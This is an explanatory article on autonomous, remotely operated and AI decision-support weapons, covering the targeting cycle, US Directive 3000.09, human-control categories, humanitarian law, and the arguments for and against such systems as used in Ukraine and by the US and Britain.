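# Autonomous and remotely directed weapons: the arguments about AI in targeting and command

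## What these systems are and how a strike passes through them

Autonomous and remotely directed weapons let an armed force attack a target with few or none of its own soldiers nearby. The debate about them covers three kinds of system. A remotely operated weapon is an uncrewed vehicle or aircraft whose movement and fire a person controls from a distance. A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets, weapons or plans, which a person accepts or rejects. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further intervention by an operator. Any of the three can use artificial intelligence, but an autonomous weapon does not need it. A magnetic sea mine, for example, fits the definition.

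The Switchblade 300 is a remotely operated American loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it. Tom Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a UK parliamentary committee in 2023, gives its weight as about 2.5 kilograms and its range as about 10 kilometres, so a soldier can carry it in a backpack and attack something well out of sight. According to the manufacturer, the operator has to approve each strike and can call it off while the munition is in flight, for instance if a civilian walks into the area.

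The best-known decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. It brings satellite images, drone video and other intelligence into one display, marks objects that its image-recognition models class as possible targets, and lets staff pass a chosen target to a unit that can hit it, since Maven has no weapons of its own. Such software is spreading. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. Their tasks included identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

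The Israeli Harpy is the clearest example of an autonomous weapon. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles until its sensor picks up a radar emission that matches its target profile (the sensor pattern that triggers an attack), then dives on the source without anyone approving that particular target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security analysis, dates this ability to the early 1990s and calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the US definition.

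Gerald Mako's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026) counts mines among the oldest autonomous weapons, because a simple trigger such as pressure or magnetism sets them off with no human oversight. It also includes torpedoes and cruise missiles among the forerunners of today's systems. Warships have carried self-firing defensive guns for decades. The Phalanx, which guards American and British ships against missiles, can reportedly track six targets at once, and in automatic mode it detects, tracks and shoots without immediate human supervision, as Watts describes. Remote operation developed separately. In October 2001 the United States began firing missiles over Afghanistan from Predator drones, which crews steered by satellite link from another continent. Over the following two decades this became a routine way for it to kill people in countries where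 it had few troops or none. Small loitering munitions later combined autonomous and remote operation, since the same airframe can often fly under either.

A force can run all of these at once. Reconnaissance drones watch the ground, software in a command post sorts the data they send back, and operators a few kilometres behind the front (or in another country) fly the armed drones. Where jamming cuts the radio link, the force can use munitions that finish an attack alone. The US Army is planning along these lines. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that on October 1, 2026 the Army's acting secretary ordered faster fielding, by fiscal year 2028, of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats, obstacle-breaching machines and reconnaissance systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous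 Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) cites a memo of November 30 and reports that the Pentagon also wants a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. People will still be on the battlefield, since the Army's list includes teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and somebody has to launch, repair and recover the machines.

### The targeting cycle

US doctrine divides an attack on a target that turns up during operations into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain.

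Finding starts with raw sensor data, such as drone video, satellite images, intercepted radio traffic or the radar track of an incoming shell. It ends with a possible target, which may be no more than a warm shape at the edge of a wood. An analyst, often at a base far outside the war zone, either searches the data for possible targets or reviews only what software has flagged. In the second case, a person may never see what the software misses.

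To fix a possible target, staff point more sensors at it and try to identify it and locate it accurately enough to aim at. Intelligence staff at a command post or further back work out whether it is, for example, a howitzer, a decoy or a tractor under a tarpaulin.

During tracking, a sensor operator or software starts from the confirmed position and keeps updating where the object is and who has come near it. The commander decides how to allocate surveillance at this stage, because a drone that stays over one gun cannot be used to watch anything else.

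The targeting step is the most important one legally. Its inputs are the tracked object, the weapons within range, the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force), the list of protected sites such as hospitals, and an estimate of the harm to civilians. The result is either an order to attack with a given weapon at a given time or a refusal. A commander with the authority to approve the strike makes this decision, normally at a headquarters and often with a military lawyer's advice.

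In the engagement, a pilot, gun crew or drone operator carries out the order to strike. How long they can still call it off depends on the weapon. An artillery shell can't be recalled once it is fired, but a remotely operated drone can turn away in its last seconds of flight.

During assessment, analysts and the commander use new images and intercepts to judge whether the strike destroyed the target, whom else it hurt, and whether to strike again. They usually do this from the same distant posts, and they may have very little evidence if no sensor covered the site.

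American planners expect machines to take over more of this. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised version of its joint targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg account, quotes a passage in it about future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine leaves commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area. Practice may be well behind the doctrine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a conference in November 2026 that developing targets still relied less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other work led by people, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*. He also declined to discuss a US strike on a girls' school in Iran whose planning had involved an AI targeting system, so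 his account is hardly disinterested.

### One howitzer, three strikes

Imagine a self-propelled howitzer under a camouflage net at the edge of an orchard, 15 kilometres behind the front. A family still lives in a farmhouse 200 metres away.

With a remotely operated weapon, a scout drone's crew spots the net and reports it. An operator in a cellar near the front flies an armed drone to the orchard and sees a barrel and tracks on the screen. A commander watching the same video from a brigade headquarters agrees that it is a howitzer and approves the attack. As the drone begins its dive, a woman comes out of the farmhouse and walks towards the trees. The operator pulls up, circles until she has gone back in, and then strikes. People make every decision, the last one seconds before impact. The weak point is the radio link. If it fails, the drone is useless or has to complete the attack without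 the operator.

The same brigade could instead use a decision-support system. The software matches a satellite image from the morning with the radar track of a shell, then marks a howitzer on the map with high confidence and notes that a rocket battery is in range. An officer at a headquarters 200 kilometres away looks at the image, checks the position against the list of protected sites and accepts the target. The commander approves, and the battery fires at the coordinates. As with the remotely operated drone, a person has approved this individual target. But the officer approved a machine's summary of evidence some hours old, and nobody in the chain saw the woman because nobody had a reason to send a drone to look.

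With an autonomous weapon, the brigade does not need to know where the howitzer is. The commander knows only that something is shelling the town from a block of farmland five kilometres square. She approves the launch of four munitions with a target profile for self-propelled howitzers, confines them to that block, and sets them to expire after 40 minutes. One of them detects a match at the orchard and dives. The commander chose the type of object, the area and the duration perhaps half an hour before the impact. The woman's walk can affect the strike only if an engineer gave the munition some way to detect people and break off.

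### Directive 3000.09

The most widely cited attempt to distinguish these cases is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track, identify and rank candidates by itself, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided that the operator chooses what to hit. "Fire and forget" homing missiles count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker has only the chosen targets in view when it switches on.

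So the drone over the orchard stays semi-autonomous even if it completes its dive after jamming cuts the link. The four munitions are autonomous. The software that marked the map is harder to classify. The directive excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system, and a program that only proposes targets seems to fall into the last group. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the whole kill chain should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring such software under the directive. There is a good case for this, because the software had determined much of the second strike before the officer opened the mark.

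The directive allows autonomous weapons, but it requires designers to build both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when and how to use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. In the orchard case, the commander who set the profile, the area and the 40 minutes could meet this requirement. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions are mainly for weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

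This text may no longer be the latest version. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that a January Pentagon AI memo had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. That reading looks doubtful, since the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as policy later that month. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* did the same when it reported a Senate committee's June vote to write the phrase into law. A firmer change came on June 5, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and yearly reviews after that. No reissued directive seems to have become public by early December. The department must notify the congressional defence committees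 within 30 days of any change, but it could have done so without a public announcement. For now, the 2023 definitions are the ones outsiders can read.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion uses a different vocabulary. A person who approves each attack is "in the loop", one who supervises and can stop attacks is "on the loop", and one who activates a weapon that then needs neither approval nor supervision is "out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to the US category of semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous weapons.

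The "loop" terms match the categories of autonomy only loosely, and writers disagree on how to pair them. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), calls on-the-loop systems "semi-autonomous" and gives the example of a self-aiming rifle that fires only at a target a human has selected. Under the US scheme, that human would be in the loop. Officials add to the confusion. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that "human in the loop" never appeared in US defence policy. In June 2026 a Pentagon official nonetheless told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which the directive does not promise.

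The distinction between on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons has a deeper problem. *Warfare* considers a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a set zone but that its commander can switch off. It argues that the two categories differ by degree, and classes the gun as out of the loop because it selects and engages targets by itself faster than a person can follow. That seems right, because the usefulness of an off switch depends on how much time and information the person holding it has. Watts notes that some operators of air-defence systems appear to have lost track of how the system was choosing its targets once their job had shifted from controlling it to supervising it.

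A weapon's hardware also does not determine its category of human control. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can reportedly run a whole mission alone. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, as Just Security recounts. The maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 says that a human operator carries out its strikes, but a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had programmed it to attack without any data link to an operator, which the maker disputes. In both cases, the category depends on how a unit used the weapon on a given day. Watts, who has catalogued dozens of such systems from open sources, concludes that outsiders generally cannot verify how they were used.

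The hardest part of drawing the boundary is deciding exactly what a person has approved. The Department of Defense accepts a "specific target group" as a valid human selection, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but considers a model of tank too general. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, the directive does not settle whether they are attacking the group the commander chose or anything that looks like a tank.

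The difference between approving a target and approving a type of target is one of degree. If the commander in the orchard case had confined her munitions to a patch 200 metres across for five minutes, knowing from a scout drone that it held one howitzer and nothing else, she would in effect have approved that howitzer. If the area were a whole district and the time a day, she would know almost nothing about what the weapon would hit. Those who find US policy sufficient can say that she exercised judgement in both cases, well in the first and perhaps badly in the second. Those who want a treaty standard of meaningful human control reply that at some point between the two she stopped deciding whom to attack.

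### The rules of war that apply

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to all these weapons, whatever they are called. Its central rules are in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their first Additional Protocol of 1977. Three of these rules matter most here.

Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military targets. They may attack the howitzer but not the farmhouse. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are also protected, so attackers may not target a crew member who walks out with raised hands, even though he was a lawful target a minute earlier.

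Under proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. There is no formula for weighing the two. Firing a small warhead at the howitzer while the family is indoors 200 metres away is probably lawful, but firing a salvo of rockets that would also level the farm might not be. Legality depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so a strike that goes wrong is not automatically a crime, and one that harms nobody may still have been unlawful.

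Precautions are the feasible steps a force must take to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing the less harmful of two workable weapons, and calling off the attack if the facts change. The three strikes differ most in how these precautions could be taken. The drone operator took one by pulling up, and the officer at headquarters could have taken one by asking for a fresh look. With the autonomous munitions, every precaution had to come before launch, through the munition's design or the choice of profile, area and time.

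Under the Martens Clause, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule exists. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, suggests that the clause may already make weapons without meaningful human control unlawful. The United States maintains that the existing rules are enough.

Article 36 of the 1977 Protocol also requires its parties to determine, when they develop or acquire a weapon, whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but its own directive requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Reviewers assess whether troops can use the weapon lawfully in the conditions it is meant for. They cannot clear any particular attack in advance, and with an autonomous weapon they rely heavily on test data to learn how often the target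 profile matches the wrong thing. The time for these reviews is getting shorter for at least counter-drone weapons. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026 calls for their legal reviews to be done within 10 days of the reviewers' receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be ample for a jammer or a net gun, but whether it is enough for a weapon that picks its own targets would depend on how much testing had been documented before the review began.

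## The case for remote and autonomous forces

Supporters of using these weapons under existing law have different reasons. Ukrainian commanders are short of soldiers and want to keep the ones they have alive. American planners want to work through more targets with fewer staff. Some roboticists and philosophers think that machines could fight more humanely than frightened people, or that it is wrong to send a soldier where a machine could go. Several of the best arguments are mainly for remote control and give much weaker support to weapons that choose their own targets.

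### Jamming and the last kilometre

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge that a pilot steers by live video. The pilot normally needs a radio link until the moment of impact. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes the problems with that link. Russian troops place portable jammers around valuable equipment. Each drowns out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses contact with the drone just as it nears its target. Larger jammers disrupt much wider areas. Hills and buildings block the signal, the controls can lag by two or three seconds, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones.

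Terminal guidance lets drones hit targets protected by small jammers. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of the target and marks it on the screen. A camera and a small computer on the drone then track the marked object and steer towards it, with or without the pilot. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, is about the size of a bar of soap and can lock on from a kilometre away, well outside a portable jammer's range. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot who goes by Mex describes a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

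CSIS estimates that ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone attacks succeed around 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and those with autonomous navigation around 70 to 80 per cent. Very skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent by hand. At these rates, an army uses on average about five to ten drones per hit in ordinary attacks, and fewer than two with autonomous navigation.

| How the drone reaches the target | Hit rate | Drones per hit |
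|---|---|---|
| By hand, most pilots | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| By hand, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 |

A commander who wants to be fairly sure of a hit needs more drones than the average number required for one. If each drone succeeds or fails independently of the others, a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit takes 15 drones at a hit rate of 15 per cent, five at 40 per cent and two at 75 per cent. A higher hit rate therefore saves many drones and much of the time a crew spends near the front launching them.

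The numbers are uncertain, though. They appear to come from interviews, some with firms that make the guidance kits, rather than from a trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without the kit. CSIS also summarises the gain as "three to four times", while its ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. A drone counts as hitting a tank if it lands within what operators call a reasonable radius, so it may miss the tank's weak spot. The Christian Science Monitor also cites a Ukrainian official who predicted a hit rate of about 80 per cent in July 2024, before CSIS reported that figure as a result. At the time, he put most units' hit rate at 30 to 50 per cent and some new pilots' at 10 per cent.

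The improvement over skilled pilots is only about 1.4 to 2.7 times. But an army that is running out of people has to rely on many new pilots, and CSIS reports that they can learn the assisted mode in half an hour to a day.

Terminal guidance was rare at first. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Kyiv contracted for in 2024, only 10,000 definitely used AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Trench Art dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

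The jamming argument justifies little autonomy. In a terminal-guidance attack, a person has normally already chosen the target, so the drone is only semi-autonomous. Both armies also fly FPV drones on a thin fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. The cable limits range and can snag, but it keeps the pilot in control to the end. Jamming supports the use of a weapon that searches for its own targets, but only where the pilot can't get close enough to see one.

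Some forces may already have used drones that attack without an operator. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* recounts a June 2026 report in which a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described ten drones that lost their communications link, found targets with onboard AI and reportedly killed Russian soldiers. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its wreckage contained an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had flown without an operator. Neither account comes from a neutral party, but if the second is right, nobody could have called off the attack.

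Jamming may also lead an autonomous weapon to attack the wrong target. On May 7, 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, one theory in the Latvian military was that jamming had disrupted the drones, which then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves.

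### Twenty people against two thousand

Supporters of faster targeting argue that software can shorten the time an army needs to notice and understand something, but the whole cycle still has to wait for a person to decide. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that in a contest with a faster opponent "a human review step can be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". It limits this claim to decisions where speed settles the outcome, and it concedes that decisions to kill are harder. Its detailed evidence comes from cyber defence, where attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws within hours.

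The most quoted evidence on targeting comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Emelia Probasco and her team interviewed people involved in Scarlet Dragon, a series of US Army exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, and watched one exercise in June 2023. She reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which handled targets that appeared suddenly and might soon vanish. That cell drew on more than 2,000 people and is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history.

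Probasco compares efficiency and headcount. She gives no rate of correct identifications or estimate of civilian harm alongside the comparison, and she explains that details of an operational system aren't suitable for publication. The 2003 cell also worked in a real war against people who hid and shot back, while Scarlet Dragon progresses from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. The headcount of 20 also leaves out outside help. At least 21 software and AI companies helped develop the system, and soldiers worked with the developers to improve an algorithm when changing weather made it perform worse, so some of the old cell's labour had probably moved to contractors.

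*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also overstates the result, citing Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. The hundredfold difference in her report is in staff (2,000 against 20), not time.

The result is impressive even with these caveats, because collecting images, finding the right unit to fire and passing requests up the chain by hand is slow and causes mistakes. Army leaders want to go much further. Probasco describes their goal as 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. That would leave 72 seconds per decision if all 20 people decided separately and did nothing else, or 3.6 seconds if a single commander made every decision.

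One objection is that speed helps only if the targets are right. If 5 per cent of the targets a headquarters approves are mistakes, going from 100 strikes to 1,000 raises the number of mistakes from 5 to 50, assuming hurried staff don't get worse at catching them. In the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran in 2026, American forces struck over 1,000 targets. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that one was a school in a building that had previously been part of a military complex, and that Iran put the dead at 168 children. If an out-of-date record led to that strike, faster software would only have made it happen sooner. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

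Defenders of the technology can answer that saved time doesn't have to go into more strikes. A headquarters that finds the howitzer in ten minutes instead of two hours could use the time saved to send a drone to look at the farmhouse. That's true, and it may be the best argument for decision-support systems. But it depends on commanders choosing to use the time that way, and a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests they would use it for more strikes. The speed argument is much stronger for a ship under missile attack, where a person may have only seconds to react and the target is the incoming missile.

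### Sparing soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser, a former US Air Force officer, made the best-known moral argument for remote weapons in *Moral Predators* (2010). Under his principle of unnecessary risk, a commander who orders someone to do a justified task must not expose that person to lethal danger unless the danger helps achieve the task in a way that safer means cannot. Police forces already accept this when they send a robot to a suspected bomb. Strawser concludes that an army fighting for a just cause has a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft if they do the job as well as crewed ones. He was writing about aircraft flown remotely by human pilots and treated fully autonomous weapons as a separate question.

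The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that frontline units in Ukraine operate at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and that a wounded soldier may wait 24 to 72 hours for evacuation, long enough to lose a leg to a treatable shrapnel wound. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* quotes a 23-year-old former infantryman, call sign Bar, who is deputy commander of a ground-robot company. He says that if these machines had been used more widely in earlier battles, "a great number of my friends would still be alive".

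Ground robots mostly carry ammunition and food forward and bring the wounded back, along roads where drones attack anything that moves. In April 2026 Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed more than 22,000 missions over three months, according to Euromaidan Press' *No infantry*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports over 25,000 for August alone. By October 19 the defence ministry had counted nearly 168,000 logistics missions since it began recording them in its Delta battlefield software. These figures come from a government at war, and they count trips rather than lives saved. Even so, supply and evacuation are the uses that sceptics dispute least. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) forecasts that ground robots will have their greatest impact in such supporting roles for the foreseeable future.

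The claim that robots can carry out assaults without infantry is much harder to establish. The first prominent example took place near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024. CSIS describes dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones that cleared mines, fired machine guns and destroyed Russian positions without infantry. Operators steered all the robots remotely. The surviving machines then drove back behind Ukrainian lines without occupying the positions.

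In April 2026, Zelensky announced that uncrewed systems alone had captured a Russian position for the first time in the war. He said that Russian soldiers had surrendered, without giving a number, and that Ukraine had lost nobody. Experts told The Moscow Times that the announcement was mainly a public-relations move but reflected a real trend (*Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026). A news account reposted by the blogger adamfoxie in *Shorts on Troops Ukraine is Turning To Robots to Help Out* (2026) dates the attack to 2025 and places it in the Kharkiv region.

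Ukrainian officials also say that robots held frontline positions for 45 days in a row in late 2025. Operators controlled them from safe locations. But the robots needed reloading every 48 hours, so a person or another machine had to reach them more than 20 times.

The largest reported attempt came in autumn 2026 near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) presents it as a robot assault that Russian drones beat back. *28 robots for an assault* (Defence24, 2026) is more cautious, noting that the footage and details come from Russian military channels. Those channels listed 18 vehicles with anti-tank launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges. A Ukrainian website dated the clash to October 28. By November 6 Ukraine's command had not confirmed the clash, and it was unclear whether infantry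 had taken part.

Operation Vivaldi, Ukraine's counteroffensive in the same sector, is a better example of what robots add. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, claims that his troops regained 277 square kilometres. Heavy drones lifted ground robots behind Russian positions, and other robots breached obstacles, laid mines, carried supplies or drove into bunkers and exploded. Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, takes the corps's own videos as evidence that robots now work with infantry in a combined force, not that they replace it.

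Soldiers still have to clear trenches, hold ground and exploit a breakthrough, as the Lowy Institute points out. Bar, an enthusiast, told Reuters that his machines struggle with physical obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench the way an infantry team can. Robots are also scarce. Ukraine planned to field more than 50,000 in 2026, but Yuliia Trybushna of NUMO Robotics told the journalist David Kirichenko that replacing most frontline positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 a year. Biletskyi's corps still aims to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026.

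Moving soldiers back does not always make them safe. *Human vs. Machine* describes how Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, hunts Ukraine's drone operators, and one brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in a week. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to be able to work from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the ultimate aim. The danger to operators is becoming an argument for autonomy separate from the one about jamming, because it would still apply if every radio link worked.

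Strawser's principle calls for protecting one's own soldiers when other things are equal. The best objection is that in war they often aren't, because protecting soldiers can put other people at risk. A ground robot's operator sees through a camera close to the ground and may see less than a soldier standing there, which would shift some of the risk from the soldier to people living nearby. Strawser can accept this, since the duty he describes lapses if the remote weapon makes the fighting less just. Critics add that leaders who risk fewer soldiers may fight more often. Strawser's argument doesn't cover this, because it compares two ways to carry out the same mission.

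### Machines without fear or rage

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that soldiers kill unlawfully because they are afraid, angry, exhausted or grieving for a friend, and that a machine need not be in any of these states. A robot also has no life to protect. A soldier who sees a figure running towards a checkpoint may shoot because waiting could kill him, whereas a robot could hold fire until the person's intent was clear, even if that meant being destroyed. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software between the targeting system and the trigger that would block any shot that broke the laws of war or the rules of engagement. He claims that such machines, though imperfect, could eventually do better than human soldiers, in narrow situations at first.

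Arkin's argument has a fairly low standard to meet, given how human soldiers have behaved. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or wrecking their property unnecessarily. Arkin also worries that people under stress fit what they see to what they expect. The standard example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. The UK government's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from 2024, makes a milder version of the same claim, that autonomous systems could improve compliance with the law through better evidence and more timely decisions.

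Ukraine offers some support for the point about self-preservation. At least two Russian soldiers have surrendered to the robots of Bar's company. When nobody minds losing a robot, its operators can take the risk of waiting for a man to come out with his hands up. But those operators were people, who could be patient because they were far from the danger. Remote control provides that distance and still leaves the decision to a person.

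A more basic weakness of Arkin's governor is that it can block a shot at a civilian only if the system has already identified the person as a civilian. Whether software can do that reliably is a separate and largely unsettled question. Arkin demonstrated the governor in simulation, where the designer specifies who is a civilian. A machine's calmness will not stop it from killing a farmer it has misidentified as a fighter. The machine will also carry out a cruel commander's orders without the reluctance that sometimes makes soldiers refuse, unless the commander leaves the governor switched on.

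*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) begins with Ramos's Ranger platoon 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. The platoon is a very good example of the exhausted soldiers Arkin describes, but Ramos uses it to argue for keeping human judgement. One man's experience can't settle the matter, but it counts against the idea that anyone who has seen soldiers fail will want machines instead.

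### The US position on existing law

The United States has long held that armed forces need no new treaty to use these weapons lawfully. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) lists three arguments that American delegates make whenever states discuss the matter in Geneva. The first is that humanitarian law already requires human judgement in distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is that a fixed standard of control would handicap forces facing opponents with no such limits. The third is that people remain accountable, because commanders set the limits of a mission, operators monitor it and lawyers review the weapon beforehand. In March 2026, more than 70 states backed a binding requirement of human control. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

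One practical reason for a flexible standard is that a gun shooting down incoming drones over a warship needs less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition over a city. A rule strict enough for the city could leave the ship defenceless. The Blaze's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026) proposes using orders that air-defence crews already know. Under "weapons free" they may engage anything they have not positively identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only what they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. The column would allow "weapons free" or "weapons tight" against warships in the Taiwan Strait and require "weapons hold" in central Tehran, where a person would have to authorise each attack.

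This is one of the more concrete proposals from supporters, and it includes the concession that a person should approve every strike in a crowded city. It works less well at sea than it appears to, because the example assumes that little civilian shipping remains in the strait. A commander would have to confirm this and keep checking it. A "weapons tight" order also depends on positive identification, so giving that order to a machine assumes that the machine can positively identify targets.

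The United States is right that the law holds people, not weapons, responsible. But a rule about who takes the blame does not ensure that the person had the time or information to prevent the harm. In their Lieber Institute analysis, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani cite reports from Gaza that Israeli staff spent about 20 seconds on each target that software proposed, though Kahn and colleagues doubt those early reports. Mako and Al-Thani accept that American rules differ from Israel's, but worry that "appropriate" judgement can become a formality in any long war that produces more targets than people can examine. They want minimum review procedures, software that staff can understand, and tighter control over the riskiest functions. Their argument is compatible with the American view that existing law is sound, but it suggests that the law needs to be supplemented by more detailed rules than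 Washington has been willing to accept internationally.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Elke Schwarz argues for asking whether current choices are likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than how to make instruments of violence comply with the law. On her view, a weapon could pass every legal review and still be one that states should not build.

### Adversaries and the British debate

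Much of the case for autonomous weapons rests on the belief that somebody else will build them anyway. Britain is a useful example because its official policy has resisted this reasoning. A 2022 Ministry of Defence paper requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the government told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that other states should not develop them either.

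In late May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to remove the human when required, "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The newspaper reported that ministers were re-examining the policy and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Carns said that his view fitted existing policy, and noted that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting 'responsibly' on military AI* reports that the government had earlier answered a House of Lords committee's call for caution by saying that potential adversaries were unlikely to be as responsible as Britain. UNA-UK, which campaigns on United Nations issues, quotes a similar line from Britain's Strategic Defence Review.

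This re-examination is separate from a formal review that began in February. The Ministry of Defence's *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026) asked companies and experts about the regulation of uncrewed and autonomous systems, as part of a government effort to cut the administrative cost of regulation to business by 25 per cent. Its stated aim is a system "as permissive and simple as possible", and the public notice does not mention the rule on human involvement. Lighter regulation could make autonomous weapons quicker to develop and test, but it would not by itself allow them to choose targets without a person.

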